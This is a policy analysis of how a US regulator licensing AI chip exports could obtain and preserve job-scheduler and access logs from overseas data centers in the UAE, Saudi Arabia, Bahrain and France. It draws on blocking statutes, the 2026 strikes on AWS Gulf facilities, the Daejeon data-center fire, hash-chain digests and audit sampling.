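The UAE's federal data protection law exempts companies in free zones that have their own data protection laws. The most important of these zones are two financial centers, the Abu Dhabi Global Market and the Dubai International Financial Centre, which also have their own courts and commercial laws. Each center's data protection rules can apply to a company registered there even if its machines are elsewhere in the country.

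Under the Dubai center's 2020 law, a company that receives a request from a public authority must take reasonable care to check that the request is valid and proportionate. If it reasonably can, it should also obtain written assurances about how the authority will treat the data. The law leaves the decision to the company and, like the EU's Data Act, favors narrow orders. The Abu Dhabi center's 2021 regulations follow the GDPR more closely, with a similar list of grounds for transfers.

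UAE federal criminal law also applies in the free zones. It punishes people who reveal secrets learned through their work without permission to disclose them, and the cybercrime law protects confidential government data. An engineer who exported an Emirati ministry's job records could be prosecuted, even if the order concerned a different customer on the same machines. The operator should therefore be able to extract one customer's entries without copying everyone else's.

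In Abu Dhabi, access to records may depend less on statutes than on the people involved. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. If G42 were the local partner in a joint venture and declined to release the scheduler logs, the American company might not know whether the refusal was commercial or came from the government. It would also have trouble defending itself in a US court, because judges weighing comity expect a company to identify the foreign law that blocks disclosure. In France, an operator can at least show the judge an opinion from SISSE.

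### Saudi transfer rules, Bahrain's cloud law and data embassies

Saudi Arabia's data protection law took effect in September 2023 and became fully enforceable a year later. The 2021 version required official approval for most transfers abroad, but the government relaxed that requirement before the law took effect. Companies may now send personal data abroad for listed purposes if they send no more than necessary and do not endanger national security. The purposes include a company's central management, which could cover sending access logs to an American headquarters. It is less clear whether the company may then pass them to a regulator. Saudi Arabia has separate, stricter rules for government data.

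Some Gulf governments have offered to apply foreign law to data on their territory, the opposite approach to localization. The idea comes from the data embassy, a set of servers in one country that another country controls and that has protections like an embassy's. In 2017, Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to set one up there, so that it would still have its government databases if an attack destroyed the copies at home.

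Under Bahrain's 2018 law on cloud services for foreign parties, the content that a foreign customer stores in a Bahraini data center is subject to the law and courts of the customer's own country. This reassures foreign customers, but it helps a licensing regulator only if the customer's home law happens to give the regulator access. If the US regulator were investigating a French customer of an American operator in Bahrain, French law would govern the customer's content, while Bahraini law would still govern the operator's own logs.

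Saudi Arabia proposed something more ambitious in April 2025, when its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment. The draft describes three kinds of hub:

- A **private hub** would be a data center for a foreign government's own use, with privileges and immunities set by an agreement between the two countries.
- An **extended hub** would let a company run a data center under a foreign country's law, again on the basis of an agreement between governments.
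- A **virtual hub** would let a Saudi provider host customers' content under the law of a designated foreign country, whose courts could issue orders about it with help from Saudi courts.

| Law | Status | Coverage of an operator's logs |
|---|---|---|
| UAE federal data protection law | In force, but apparently without implementing regulations | Personal data, outside free zones with their own laws |
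| Data protection laws of the Dubai and Abu Dhabi financial centers | In force | Personal data held by companies in those zones |
| Saudi data protection law | In force | Personal data |
| Saudi Global AI Hub Law | Draft; apparently not enacted | Depends on the type of hub and the agreement between governments |
| Bahrain's 2018 cloud law | In force | None; it covers foreign customers' content |

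An extended hub under US law would suit a US licensing regulator best, because the American operator could answer an order for its logs without asking whether Saudi law allowed it. The Saudi government would have agreed to this before any chips arrived. The agreement would need to name operational records, because a general promise about customers' data might leave the logs under Saudi law. It would also have to let US officials visit the site if the regulator wanted to check the logs against the machines.

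The same design could block the regulator's access to records. If an American company ran a hub for another country's government, that country's law would apply, and its government might treat the scheduler logs as state secrets. The regulator would then have to deal with that government as well as the one in Riyadh. It could avoid this by settling access to the logs before letting the company send chips to such a hub.

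## The March 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers and the loss of records

An agreement on access to a Gulf data center is of little use if the logs no longer exist when the regulator asks for them. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, runs in the UAE and Bahrain. Six months later, AWS told customers that it could not recover some of the data stored there.

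### The attacks

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are separate sites that can take over from one another. This protects customers from a fire or power failure at one site. All the zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026).

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in late February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. AWS first said that "objects" had struck one of its data centers at about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on March 1 and started a fire (quoted in 404 Media, *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*). Around 60 services went down. The next day AWS confirmed that drones had hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings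 and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

Two of AWS's three UAE zones failed at the same time, so the usual plan of switching to another zone did not work (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). AWS told customers to move to other regions, send their internet traffic elsewhere and use their own remote backups to restore what they could not reach.

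On March 24, AWS confirmed that drone attacks had disrupted its Bahrain region again, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Pattanaik's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations there once more around April 1. A second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

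On April 30, AWS warned that repairs in the UAE and Bahrain would take several months. Some customers' systems in the UAE still worked, but AWS's status page listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. In mid-September, AWS still could not say when either region would return to normal. It promised an update on the UAE "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

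Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain facility because of its supposed role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that AWS would not comment on the claim, and that the strikes were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a war. If Iran did choose its targets this way, a large AI campus with American customers would be at similar risk, and the records a regulator would be most likely to lose are those from the sites it has the most reason to monitor.

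### What AWS could not recover

The length of the outage does not show how much data AWS lost, since a disk can survive in a building without power. AWS first acknowledged permanent losses on September 15, in two updates quoted in Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026):

- **Bahrain:** AWS cannot restore data held exclusively in the region.
- **UAE:** AWS cannot restore data held exclusively in one of the three zones. It is still working on the other two zones and on shared regional systems.

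Customers with a second copy of their data outside the affected area did not lose it. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement in Haranas' *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reported that AWS has not disclosed how much data it lost or how many customers lost data permanently.

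Bahrain's second zone failed about a month after the first strike, so customers with data there probably had several weeks to copy it abroad. Customers whose only copy was in the UAE zone that AWS later gave up on may not have had that chance, so they would have needed a backup elsewhere before March 1.

The business news publisher EnterpriseAM moved its website to another AWS region and restored the missing data by hand from local systems in its office.

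### Banks and public bodies with local storage rules

Several consumer apps, including the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem, also recovered within days as companies moved them to AWS data centers abroad. Customers that had to keep their data in the country could not legally do the same. Christian describes government agencies, banks and healthcare providers that had to wait for local facilities to recover. They risked a fine if they backed up their data abroad, but keeping all of it at home meant an attack could destroy it.

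Christian does not name an organization that stayed offline because of such a rule. Customers of at least four UAE banks lost access to some digital services. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its services after about 48 hours but did not give the cause, according to The National's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48 hour disruption* (2026). It is therefore unclear how much of any bank's outage was due to storage rules and how much to the difficulty of moving its systems.

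Article 6 of the Central Bank of the UAE's *Outsourcing Regulation for Banks* (2021) requires each bank to keep its "Master System of Record" in the country at all times. This record covers all the data the bank needs for its core activities, including confidential customer data. With the central bank's approval, a branch of a foreign bank may instead keep a local copy that it updates at least once a day.

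The regulation does not expressly prohibit a second copy abroad, but a bank may not share customers' confidential data outside the UAE without the central bank's approval and each customer's prior written consent. A bank could in principle have obtained both before the war, but getting consent from every customer after its data center caught fire would have been impractical.

The central bank wrote these rules partly to protect its own access. It prohibits banks from storing data in any country whose secrecy laws would limit what supervisors can see, and it requires outsourcing contracts to let its inspectors visit the provider. The copy that a foreign branch keeps in the UAE is a domestic mirror for the central bank, which acts as the home regulator. In March 2026, that mirror was in the country under attack, while the foreign bank's original records abroad were probably safe. Keeping a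 copy near the regulator makes it easier to inspect, but not necessarily safer, since that depends on where the regulator is.

### Temporary permission, then the same rule

The Central Bank of the UAE responded with short-term "no-objection certificates" that let banks move some data abroad. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) described them on March 10 and found no similar moves elsewhere in the Gulf.

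Banking executives told the trade site Unlock Blockchain that the central bank was considering each request for backup systems abroad individually and had not named preferred countries. Executives at two banks said financial institutions had asked for this option earlier, as a precaution. The central bank had not permanently changed its policy.

The certificates could help a bank keep operating and copy data it could still read, but not recover data that existed only on the disks AWS failed to restore. A regulator that wants records to survive therefore has to permit copying them abroad before an emergency.

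The central bank replaced its operational risk rules later in the year but still requires financial institutions to keep the Master System of Record in the UAE, with an exception for foreign branches, according to Crowe's *UAE Central Bank Operational Risk Management Regulation* (2026). A notice dated July 24 informed institutions of the new regulation, which also requires them to test recovery plans for critical operations at least once a year and report serious disruptions within four hours.

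The UAE central bank's new operational risk rules took effect on September 14, according to Rasheed (2026), in *UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector*. AWS announced the permanent losses the next day. The rules apply to banks, insurers and other licensed financial institutions. Pinsent Masons' *UAE financial institutions face tougher resilience and outsourcing requirements under new rules* suggests that the war may have influenced their emphasis on resilience. The central bank demanded better recovery plans but kept its local storage requirement.

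The central bank has also launched a "sovereign financial cloud" with Core42, G42's cloud business. This may give supervisors better access, but if many banks keep their only copies of records there, one attack could destroy them all. A data embassy like Estonia's would address both supervisors' access and the risk of loss.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea lost government files in peacetime when a lithium-ion battery caught fire on September 26, 2025, at the National Information Resources Service, a state data center in Daejeon. Workers were moving batteries from the backup power system when the fire started. It lasted about 22 hours and destroyed 96 government systems, and officials shut down hundreds more.

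The worst loss was G-Drive, an online storage service where about 125,000 civil servants kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no copy outside the center. The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most because it had told all its staff to store their work there.

The interior ministry said G-Drive was too large and too slow for external backup. Other systems at the center had daily backups on separate equipment, and many also had copies at another site. Storage prices alone do not explain why G-Drive had no external backup, since a second copy would have cost about $20,000 a month at $23 per terabyte. Moving that much data through a slow system would have been harder.

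The government had its systems running again by the end of the year, but it could not restore the G-Drive files from the destroyed equipment. Officials recovered some of the files from their own computers, e-mails and printed copies. The government's approval system also still held the final documents that had gone through it. Drafts and working notes were more likely to be lost, and an investigator might need them to learn how officials reached a decision.

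The fire also disabled the system that kept the center's own inventory, so managers could not say exactly which systems they had been running. Officials first counted 647 affected systems, using a list that staff had compiled partly from memory. When they restored the inventory system almost two weeks later, the count rose to 709.

### Legal access and survival

To get a record, a regulator needs the right to obtain it, and a readable copy must still exist. Either condition can fail on its own. French law might delay the release of logs that are intact at the French site. An operator in the UAE might be free to send its logs but unable to do so because a fire has destroyed them.

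Subpoenas, license conditions and agreements between governments only address the right to obtain records. An operator that has promised to deliver its logs within 14 days cannot do so if the only copy was destroyed. The regulator could penalize the operator for not making a backup, but only if the license required one.

Where a second copy is kept determines which problems it solves.

| Event | Second site in the same region | Copy in a third country | Copy in the home regulator's country |
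|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at the original site | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| War across the region | May be lost too | Survives, unless the war spreads there | Survives, unless the war spreads there |
| Host government seizes the records or forbids their release | Little help, if the site is in the same country | May help, but the third country's law also applies | Regulator can seek the existing copy, though the operator's local staff may face penalties |
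| Operator refuses to cooperate | No help | Little help without that country's cooperation | Regulator can ask a local court to order production |

A second site in the same region would have saved the G-Drive files, but it was not enough in Bahrain. AWS acknowledged that the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand".

Records backed up in a third country may also be subject to that country's laws. After the strikes, companies were moving traffic to India and Singapore, according to Reuters reporting cited in Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*, and AWS also suggested Europe as a destination. If an American operator backed up its Abu Dhabi logs in Frankfurt, the backups would be safe from a strike on the UAE. But the GDPR and Article 32 of the Data Act could then apply to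 the backups, which might make them harder for a US regulator to get than the originals in Abu Dhabi.

A copy kept in the United States would avoid that problem and survive a Gulf war. The operator would still need permission under host country law to send it. The host government could stop later updates, but the regulator would keep whatever had already arrived.

### What the losses mean for an operator's logs

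The AWS updates concern customers' data. AWS has not disclosed whether it lost any of its own scheduler, access or hardware logs, so the strikes are not evidence that operational records were lost. A global cloud company probably keeps some of these records centrally, especially for billing, but a joint venture that runs a single AI data center may have no other site to keep them at.

G-Drive is also an imperfect comparison, because it held documents that people wrote and edited. Machines produce scheduler logs in a regular format, and operators can send them elsewhere automatically, so they are easier to copy than office files. But if the only copy of a log is lost, employees are unlikely to have the missing entries in their e-mail.

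A fire that destroys a storage server destroys the logs on it as well as the customer files. The two cases therefore support keeping a copy of important logs off site, and the strikes support keeping it outside the region. A lawful backup in any safe place would have prevented the losses, so the argument for keeping a copy in the regulator's own country depends on the legal obstacles to getting records from abroad.

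If a drone strike destroyed the Abu Dhabi site's logs the day before the regulator ordered the site to hand over 90 days of them, the regulator would have to rely on billing and export records, which cannot replace the logs.

The regulator would also need to know how many chips the strike destroyed. If the inventory records burned with the building, the operator could report that a missing chip was in the wreckage, and the regulator would have trouble proving that someone had removed it earlier.

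## Whether a license should require copies of records at home

The strike in that example would have done much less harm if the license had required a second copy of the logs somewhere safe. A license could require that copy to be in the United States, or it could rely on weaker conditions that are easier to fit with foreign law. There are six main options:

1. **A full mirror.** The operator keeps a current copy of everything at the site in the United States, including customer content.
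2. **An operational mirror.** The operator copies only its operational records.
3. **Log digests.** The logs stay abroad, and the operator sends the regulator short fingerprints of them that reveal any later change.
4. **An undertaking with a lawyer's opinion.** The operator promises to deliver its logs within a fixed time, and a lawyer confirms that host country law allows it. This combines the SEC's rules for foreign brokers and swap dealers.
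5. **An independent custodian.** A company that neither the operator nor the regulator controls keeps a copy and releases it on agreed terms.
6. **An agreement between regulators.** The host government lets the home regulator's inspectors visit the site and read the logs there.

### How much data a mirror would hold

Take a site with 100,000 AI chips in 12,500 servers. Suppose its monitoring software records 50 measurements per chip every second, such as temperature and power, and stores each one in 8 bytes:

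100,000 × 50 × 8 bytes = 40 MB per second ≈ 3.5 TB per day

If the operator sends home only one set of readings a minute, the total falls to 58 GB a day. One 32-byte digest per server per hour comes to only 9.6 MB a day.

Published figures from a real machine suggest these estimates are high. *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics*, by Shin, Osborne and colleagues, describes the monitoring system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which collects 4.2 to 4.5 TB a day. About 3.3 TB of that comes from the storage system, and only about 537 GB is power and temperature readings from the computing hardware. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer has about 37,600 accelerators, so at the same rate a site with 100,000 would produce about 1.4 TB of these readings a day, less than half the estimate above.

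Job scheduler logs, which a licensing regulator needs most, are among the easiest records to copy because they are small. The scheduler at Oak Ridge produces only about 11 MB a day, so 90 days of its logs would take up about 1 GB. A commercial cloud that runs many short jobs would produce more, but even 100 times as much would fit on a laptop.

| What the operator copies | Per day | After one year | Monthly cloud bill by then, at $23 per TB |
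|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading, every second | 3.5 TB | 1,260 TB | $29,000 |
| One set of readings a minute | 58 GB | 21 TB | $480 |
| Scheduler logs, at Oak Ridge's rate | 11 MB | 4 GB | 9 cents |
| Hourly digests | 9.6 MB | 3.5 GB | 8 cents |

Buying disks would cost less over time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a 28 TB drive at about €500 in early 2026. At that price, storing every reading for a year would take about 45 drives and cost €22,500. Staff, security and spare copies would add much more.

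A full mirror would be much larger because it would include customer content. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips running a language model for customers could send out up to 1,260 petabytes a year, and that the disks to store it would cost about €22.5 million. They call this a pessimistic upper bound because it assumes that about 200 bytes of formatting are stored with every word or part of a word. Even then, they estimate that the disks would cost less than 1% as much as the data center.

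The main objection to requiring a full copy at home is therefore privacy rather than cost. Cloud companies would have to weaken their customers' privacy to copy models, training data and conversations that a licensing regulator seldom needs, and the benefit doesn't justify that.

### How log digests work

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a digest. In a hash chain, the operator computes each digest from the new log entry and the previous digest, so the latest digest depends on every entry before it.

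In a toy version, we start with 100. For each job, we multiply the previous digest by 7, add the number of chips the job used, and keep the last three digits.

| Job | Chips | Calculation | Digest | Digest if someone changes job B to 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | 7 × 100 + 512 = 1,212 | 212 | 212 |
| B | 4,096 | 7 × 212 + 4,096 = 5,580 | 580 | 508 |
| C | 256 | 7 × 580 + 256 = 4,316 | 316 | 812 |

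The operator sends the regulator the last digest, 316, and keeps the log. Months later the regulator asks for the log and recalculates the digest. If it gets a different number, such as 812, someone has changed the log.

The toy function is easy to cheat because changing job B to 1,096 chips also gives 580. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 32-byte digests. Nobody knows a practical way to find two logs with the same SHA-256 digest.

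The operator must send the digests quickly to someone it does not control. AWS provides digests for its CloudTrail logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that relying on them requires trusting AWS, which fails if AWS is a party to the dispute. An operator that sends its regulator a digest every hour could still rewrite the past hour's records, but nothing earlier.

If a fire destroyed the servers in Abu Dhabi, the regulator could use its digests to check any surviving copy of the log, but could not reconstruct the log from them.

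A digest also cannot prove that an entry was true when the operator wrote it. An operator that records 1,024 chips for a job that used 4,096 will still produce a valid chain. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, aim to protect entries written before an intruder takes control of a machine, but not those written afterward. A dishonest operator controls its machines from the start, so digests protect a regulator less than they protect a hacked company.

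Entries can also disappear before the software adds them to the chain. Zhao and colleagues found that existing logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries under heavy load, while the researchers' own design lost almost none. Those systems log the requests that programs make to the operating system, which are far more frequent than new jobs, so a scheduler is unlikely to lose entries this way.

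Finally, a digest of a short entry can reveal the entry's contents. Cankaya and colleagues warn that someone could guess the contents, hash each guess and look for a matching digest. At the speed they assume for a specialized chip, 200 trillion guesses a second, an attacker could try every combination of a million account numbers and 100,000 chip counts in less than a millisecond. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and revealing that number only when it hands over the entry.

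### Checking logs without exporting them

Someone still has to check that the logs are accurate. Researchers who study how to verify compliance with AI agreements have suggested ways to do this without sending complete logs abroad.

In the system Cankaya and colleagues propose, the verifier holds only digests, and the operator must be able to produce the matching data for any digest the verifier picks. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, a verifier would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1% of its records.

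The proposed design covers a data center's network traffic and nobody has built it yet, but the same arithmetic applies to logs. In 90 days, the 12,500 servers at the example site would produce 27 million server-hours of telemetry, or 311 TB. A sample of 3,200 server-hours would take up about 37 GB. The 96% figure assumes that the verifier can recognize a false record, which requires independent evidence such as a separate power meter.

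*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a data center could keep a registry of what its chips did and let a verifier confirm entries, to show that too few unconfirmed chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run that reached the AI Act's threshold would occupy the cluster for 29 days and use about 6.9 million of them. Once inspectors had confirmed about 68% of the chip-hours, too few would remain to hide such a run at that site. The customer could still split the run among several sites or use the chips more efficiently than the inspectors assumed.

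Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a simpler audit that could start within about a year. Twice a year, a cloud company would use its allocation logs to add up the computing each customer received, and check the total against the chip-hours it billed. An operator hiding a job would then have to falsify its accounts as well as its logs. They rate the method as moderately effective and note that customers could evade it by spreading their work among several providers.

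The same researchers doubt that BIS has the staff to do much of this itself. They suggest using private auditors, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

Site visits help, but inspectors can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who are accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly prepared for an inspection by setting up non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore test that the machines run and compare them with the power and job logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests installing cameras and checking for hidden rooms during construction.

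### Does routine copying avoid blocking statutes?

All these checks depend on the host government's cooperation, while a mirror (a copy of the records kept in the United States) might work without it. Supporters of a mirror can argue that a blocking statute stops companies from answering requests from foreign authorities, but that an operator that copies its logs to headquarters every night is not answering a request, since the logs are already in the United States when the regulator asks for them. This argument is only partly right for France and mostly right for the Gulf.

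The French statute applies even without a demand for information. As translated in IADC's *No More Safe Harbour*, Article 1 bis prohibits sharing information to establish evidence "in view of" foreign proceedings, as well as during them. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Regain d'intérêt pour la loi dite de blocage dans les investigations* quotes the French text, which covers information "tendant à" (tending toward) the creation of evidence. That could include information that ends up as evidence even if the sender had another purpose.

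A copy that headquarters uses every day for billing and planning is most likely to fall outside this rule, because the company would keep it even if the license didn't require it. If the company keeps a copy only because of the license, that copy looks much more like evidence collected in advance.

*Behrens v. Arconic*, an American lawsuit over the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in England, involved copies already in the United States. Arconic's French subsidiary had created the documents, and its law firm kept many of them in databases in the United States. The court appointed Noëlle Lenoir, a former member of France's constitutional court, as an expert on French law. She concluded that storing the documents on a server in New York did not exempt Arconic from the blocking statute.

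In *Memorandum re French Blocking Statute Discovery Dispute*, Judge Baylson (2020) weighed the *Aérospatiale* factors and required the plaintiffs to use the Hague Evidence Convention. He treated the location of the documents as a neutral factor because French employees had created them in France but Arconic could open them in the United States.

This ruling is a serious problem for the routine-copying argument, though a licensing regulator could distinguish it. The plaintiffs asked for a very broad set of documents they did not urgently need, and the Convention gave them a fairly quick alternative. A regulator cannot use the Convention, and it could limit its order to important logs. Baylson also relied on a contract under which Arconic merely processed the documents for its subsidiary, which he took as a sign that Arconic did not really control them. A license should therefore require the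 American company to keep its copy as its own business record.

Other American judges have given the French statute less weight. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Treats French Blocking Statute, Swiss Bank Secrecy Law Differently* describes a court that called the statute "riddled with loopholes" and ordered production of bank records held in France, Jordan and the UAE, but deferred to Swiss bank secrecy. Rouhette and Barda object that "blocking statute" is a misleading name, since the law only channels requests through international agreements. Their description is fair for lawsuits, but a licensing regulator has no such agreement to use.

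A mirror makes it harder for France to prevent disclosure, even if French law still applies to the copy. The regulator can ask an American court for the files held in the United States, so no employee in France has to extract the logs and risk prosecution. France might still prosecute the people who set up the copying, but its officials could not take back records that had already arrived.

Under the GDPR, copying records abroad in advance is much harder to justify than sending data in response to a single order. The European Data Protection Board considers consent usually an inappropriate basis when an authority is exercising official powers. It adds that a company cannot claim a legitimate interest in storing personal data preventively in order to share them with law enforcement, if this is unrelated to its own business.

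The Board also concluded in one earlier case that people's privacy outweighed a company's interest in avoiding foreign sanctions. An operator that says it must copy personal data to keep its US license would face the same objection.

The operator can avoid much of this problem by using account codes in the nightly copy and keeping in France the file that links those codes to people. French authorities might still consider the codes personal data, but the operator could justify the transfer more easily. An operator with SecNumCloud certification could not send its infrastructure logs even in this form.

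Digests raise the fewest legal problems because they reveal almost nothing. Article 1 bis, read literally, could still cover them, since a digest is technical information whose only purpose is to serve as evidence. An operator should ask SISSE before sending any.

The argument for copying records in advance is stronger in the Gulf. The UAE appears to have no general blocking statute, and an operator worried about the country's secrecy laws could leave the Emirati government's jobs out of the copy and report only their total chip-hours. Saudi Arabia's allowance for central management is a better fit for a copy that headquarters uses than for one made for a regulator.

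The Emirati government has more reason to consent to the mirror while it is waiting for American chips than after it has them. The United States could include that consent in the agreement approving the chips. The UAE could still withdraw it later, but the regulator would keep whatever the operator had copied by then.

### Custodians and agreements between regulators

A custodian could hold the logs encrypted with two keys, one kept by the custodian and the other by the operator, so that neither could read them alone. This would reassure customers who do not want a government to hold their records. It would also preserve the logs if the custodian kept them far enough from the site.

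Using a custodian would not get around the French statute. A French government advice sheet, La Sécurité économique au quotidien's *Comment réagir face à une demande de communication d'informations émanant d'une autorité*, says foreign authorities sometimes make requests through auditors or monitors acting for them. It tells companies to contact SISSE about such requests as early as possible. A custodian in France could lawfully preserve the logs but would probably need official approval before releasing them to an American regulator.

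An agreement between governments could give that approval in advance, and French law has a precedent. *Article L821-12-4 of the French Commercial code*, as translated by French Business Law, exempts the High Council, which oversaw French auditors, from the blocking statute for specified purposes. France could create a similar exemption for whichever agency it chose to work with a computing regulator.

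The choice of procedure would determine whether the regulator got its logs in time. According to Lenoir's report in the Arconic case, a formal request to a French court generally takes four weeks to a year. But the justice ministry usually takes two to six days to authorize a commissioner, a lawyer appointed to collect evidence in France. An agreement that let a pre-approved person collect the logs might therefore meet a 14-day deadline.

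But an agreement does not preserve the logs, and either government can stop honoring it. It could also take years to negotiate, so a regulator that needs access to the French site soon should start with conditions the operator can meet by itself.

### How the six conditions compare

| Condition | Speed | Survival of the logs | Resistance to tampering | Host country law | Confidentiality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
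| Full mirror | Days | Good | Weak unless the regulator also has digests | Very hard to justify in France; difficult in the UAE | Very poor | Up to €22.5 million in disks a year |
| Operational mirror | Days | Good | Weak unless the regulator also has digests | Probably lawful in the UAE; doubtful in France unless headquarters needs the copy | Fair; better without names | $500 to $29,000 a month for storage after a year |
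| Log digests | No faster than before | None | Strong against later changes | Few problems | Very good, with random numbers added | Almost nothing |
| Undertaking with a lawyer's opinion | Two weeks, if the law allows | None | None | Checked before the license starts | Good | About $25,000 per opinion |
| Independent custodian | Days in the United States; weeks or more in France | Good, if far from the site | Good after the copy arrives | Same limits on release to the regulator | Good | Fees as well as storage |
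| Agreement between regulators | Slow to negotiate, then days or weeks | None | Inspectors can compare logs with machines | Best | Good | Mostly staff and travel |

A mirror offers little protection against tampering if the operator runs both the original server and the copy, because it can change both. The regulator needs the digests to know whether the copy still matches what the operator first recorded.

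Digests cost so little that a license should require them everywhere. It should also require an undertaking with a lawyer's opinion, since the opinion reveals legal problems before the machines start running. An operational mirror gives the regulator a surviving copy that it can get through its own courts, which neither digests nor an undertaking can provide. The license should require a mirror wherever host country law allows it, as it probably does in Abu Dhabi.

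For data centers in France, the license should require a copy at home of only the records that headquarters already needs for billing and security, with codes instead of names. It should also require a backup elsewhere in the EU. The regulator would have to rely on an agreement with a French authority for access to the remaining records.

### Objections to a mirror

Copies of records can be stolen. Scheduler logs can show how much computing an AI developer uses and when it starts a large training run, which foreign spies and competitors would like to know. Copies of every operator's logs on one government server would be a tempting target. The regulator can reduce the risk by letting each operator keep its own mirror, leaving out names, and requiring operators to delete old logs. A second copy would still need protection, which is a good reason not to require a copy of every reading.

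If a license requires copies of an overseas data center's logs to be kept in the United States, prosecutors, tax officials and companies suing a customer may try to get them. The Stored Communications Act would give customers little protection in private lawsuits, because it lets a provider share records other than content with anyone except a US government agency. US courts can already order a company to produce records it controls abroad, so for most American operators the copies would make these requests easier but would not give courts a new power. The change would be greater for a joint venture, whose logs might otherwise be out of reach. A license can limit what the regulator does with the logs, but only Congress can stop courts from ordering their production.

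If the United States demands copies of logs held in France and Abu Dhabi, other governments can demand copies of logs held in Virginia, and China could cite the American license as a precedent. Other countries can adopt such rules even if the United States does not, as India already has for company accounts. But an American requirement would make those rules harder to oppose, and the Stored Communications Act would not stop operators from complying with them.

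The regulator can limit this problem by asking only for records that the United States would be willing to send in return. The United States would probably let American sites send hourly digests to France, but it would be much less willing to let them send China a list of customers and their jobs. The license could offer reciprocity to countries that sign an agreement, so that France, if it signed, would get the same access to the US logs of French operators. That would give France a reason to cooperate without committing the United States to share anything with China.

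The regulator could reduce the risk of breaching Article 19.12 of the USMCA trade agreement by letting Canadian and Mexican operators give an undertaking instead of keeping copies in the United States. It could also reduce the risk by storing the copies on its own servers, but the Stored Communications Act bans giving customer records to a US agency, so this would need permission from Congress or the customers.

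### The order in Abu Dhabi and France

The regulator still wants 90 days of logs from both sites within 14 days. If Congress has allowed operators to hand them over, the result depends on which condition the license contained.

| Condition | Abu Dhabi, logs intact | Abu Dhabi, logs destroyed | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mirror | The regulator gets the logs from the US copy within days | Same, up to the last update | The operator probably could not have created the copy lawfully |
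| Operational mirror | The regulator gets the logs from the US copy within days | Same, up to the last update | The regulator gets scheduler logs with codes, but needs French help for names |
| Log digests | The operator must still send the logs; the regulator can then check them for changes | The digests are useless without another copy | French law still limits release of the logs |
| Undertaking with a lawyer's opinion | The logs probably arrive on time, if the local partner has agreed | The operator breaks its promise | The lawyer probably warns the regulator in advance that direct delivery may be illegal |
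| Independent custodian | A custodian outside the Gulf delivers the logs | Same, up to the last update | A custodian in France waits for official approval |
| Agreement between regulators | Inspectors read the logs on site | Inspectors can only examine the wreckage | A French authority collects and sends the logs |

With an operational mirror and digests, the regulator could start examining the Abu Dhabi logs the same day, checking them against the digests and adding up the customer's chip-hours. The access logs might show that most logins came from a network address that did not belong to the customer, and the billing records might show who paid. If the mirror contained codes instead of names, the regulator would have to ask the operator for the names. Either way, it would still have to consider whether the operator had recorded everything truthfully.

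In France, the regulator would first look at the coded scheduler logs. If one account had used far more computing than the customer declared, the regulator could ask the French authority for the names and logins behind that account alone. Such a narrow request would be easier to defend in both countries. But the regulator should not count on getting the names within 14 days unless the agreement sets that deadline.

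### Sample license wording

The wording below would need changes to fit a particular statute, and the numbers are only starting points.

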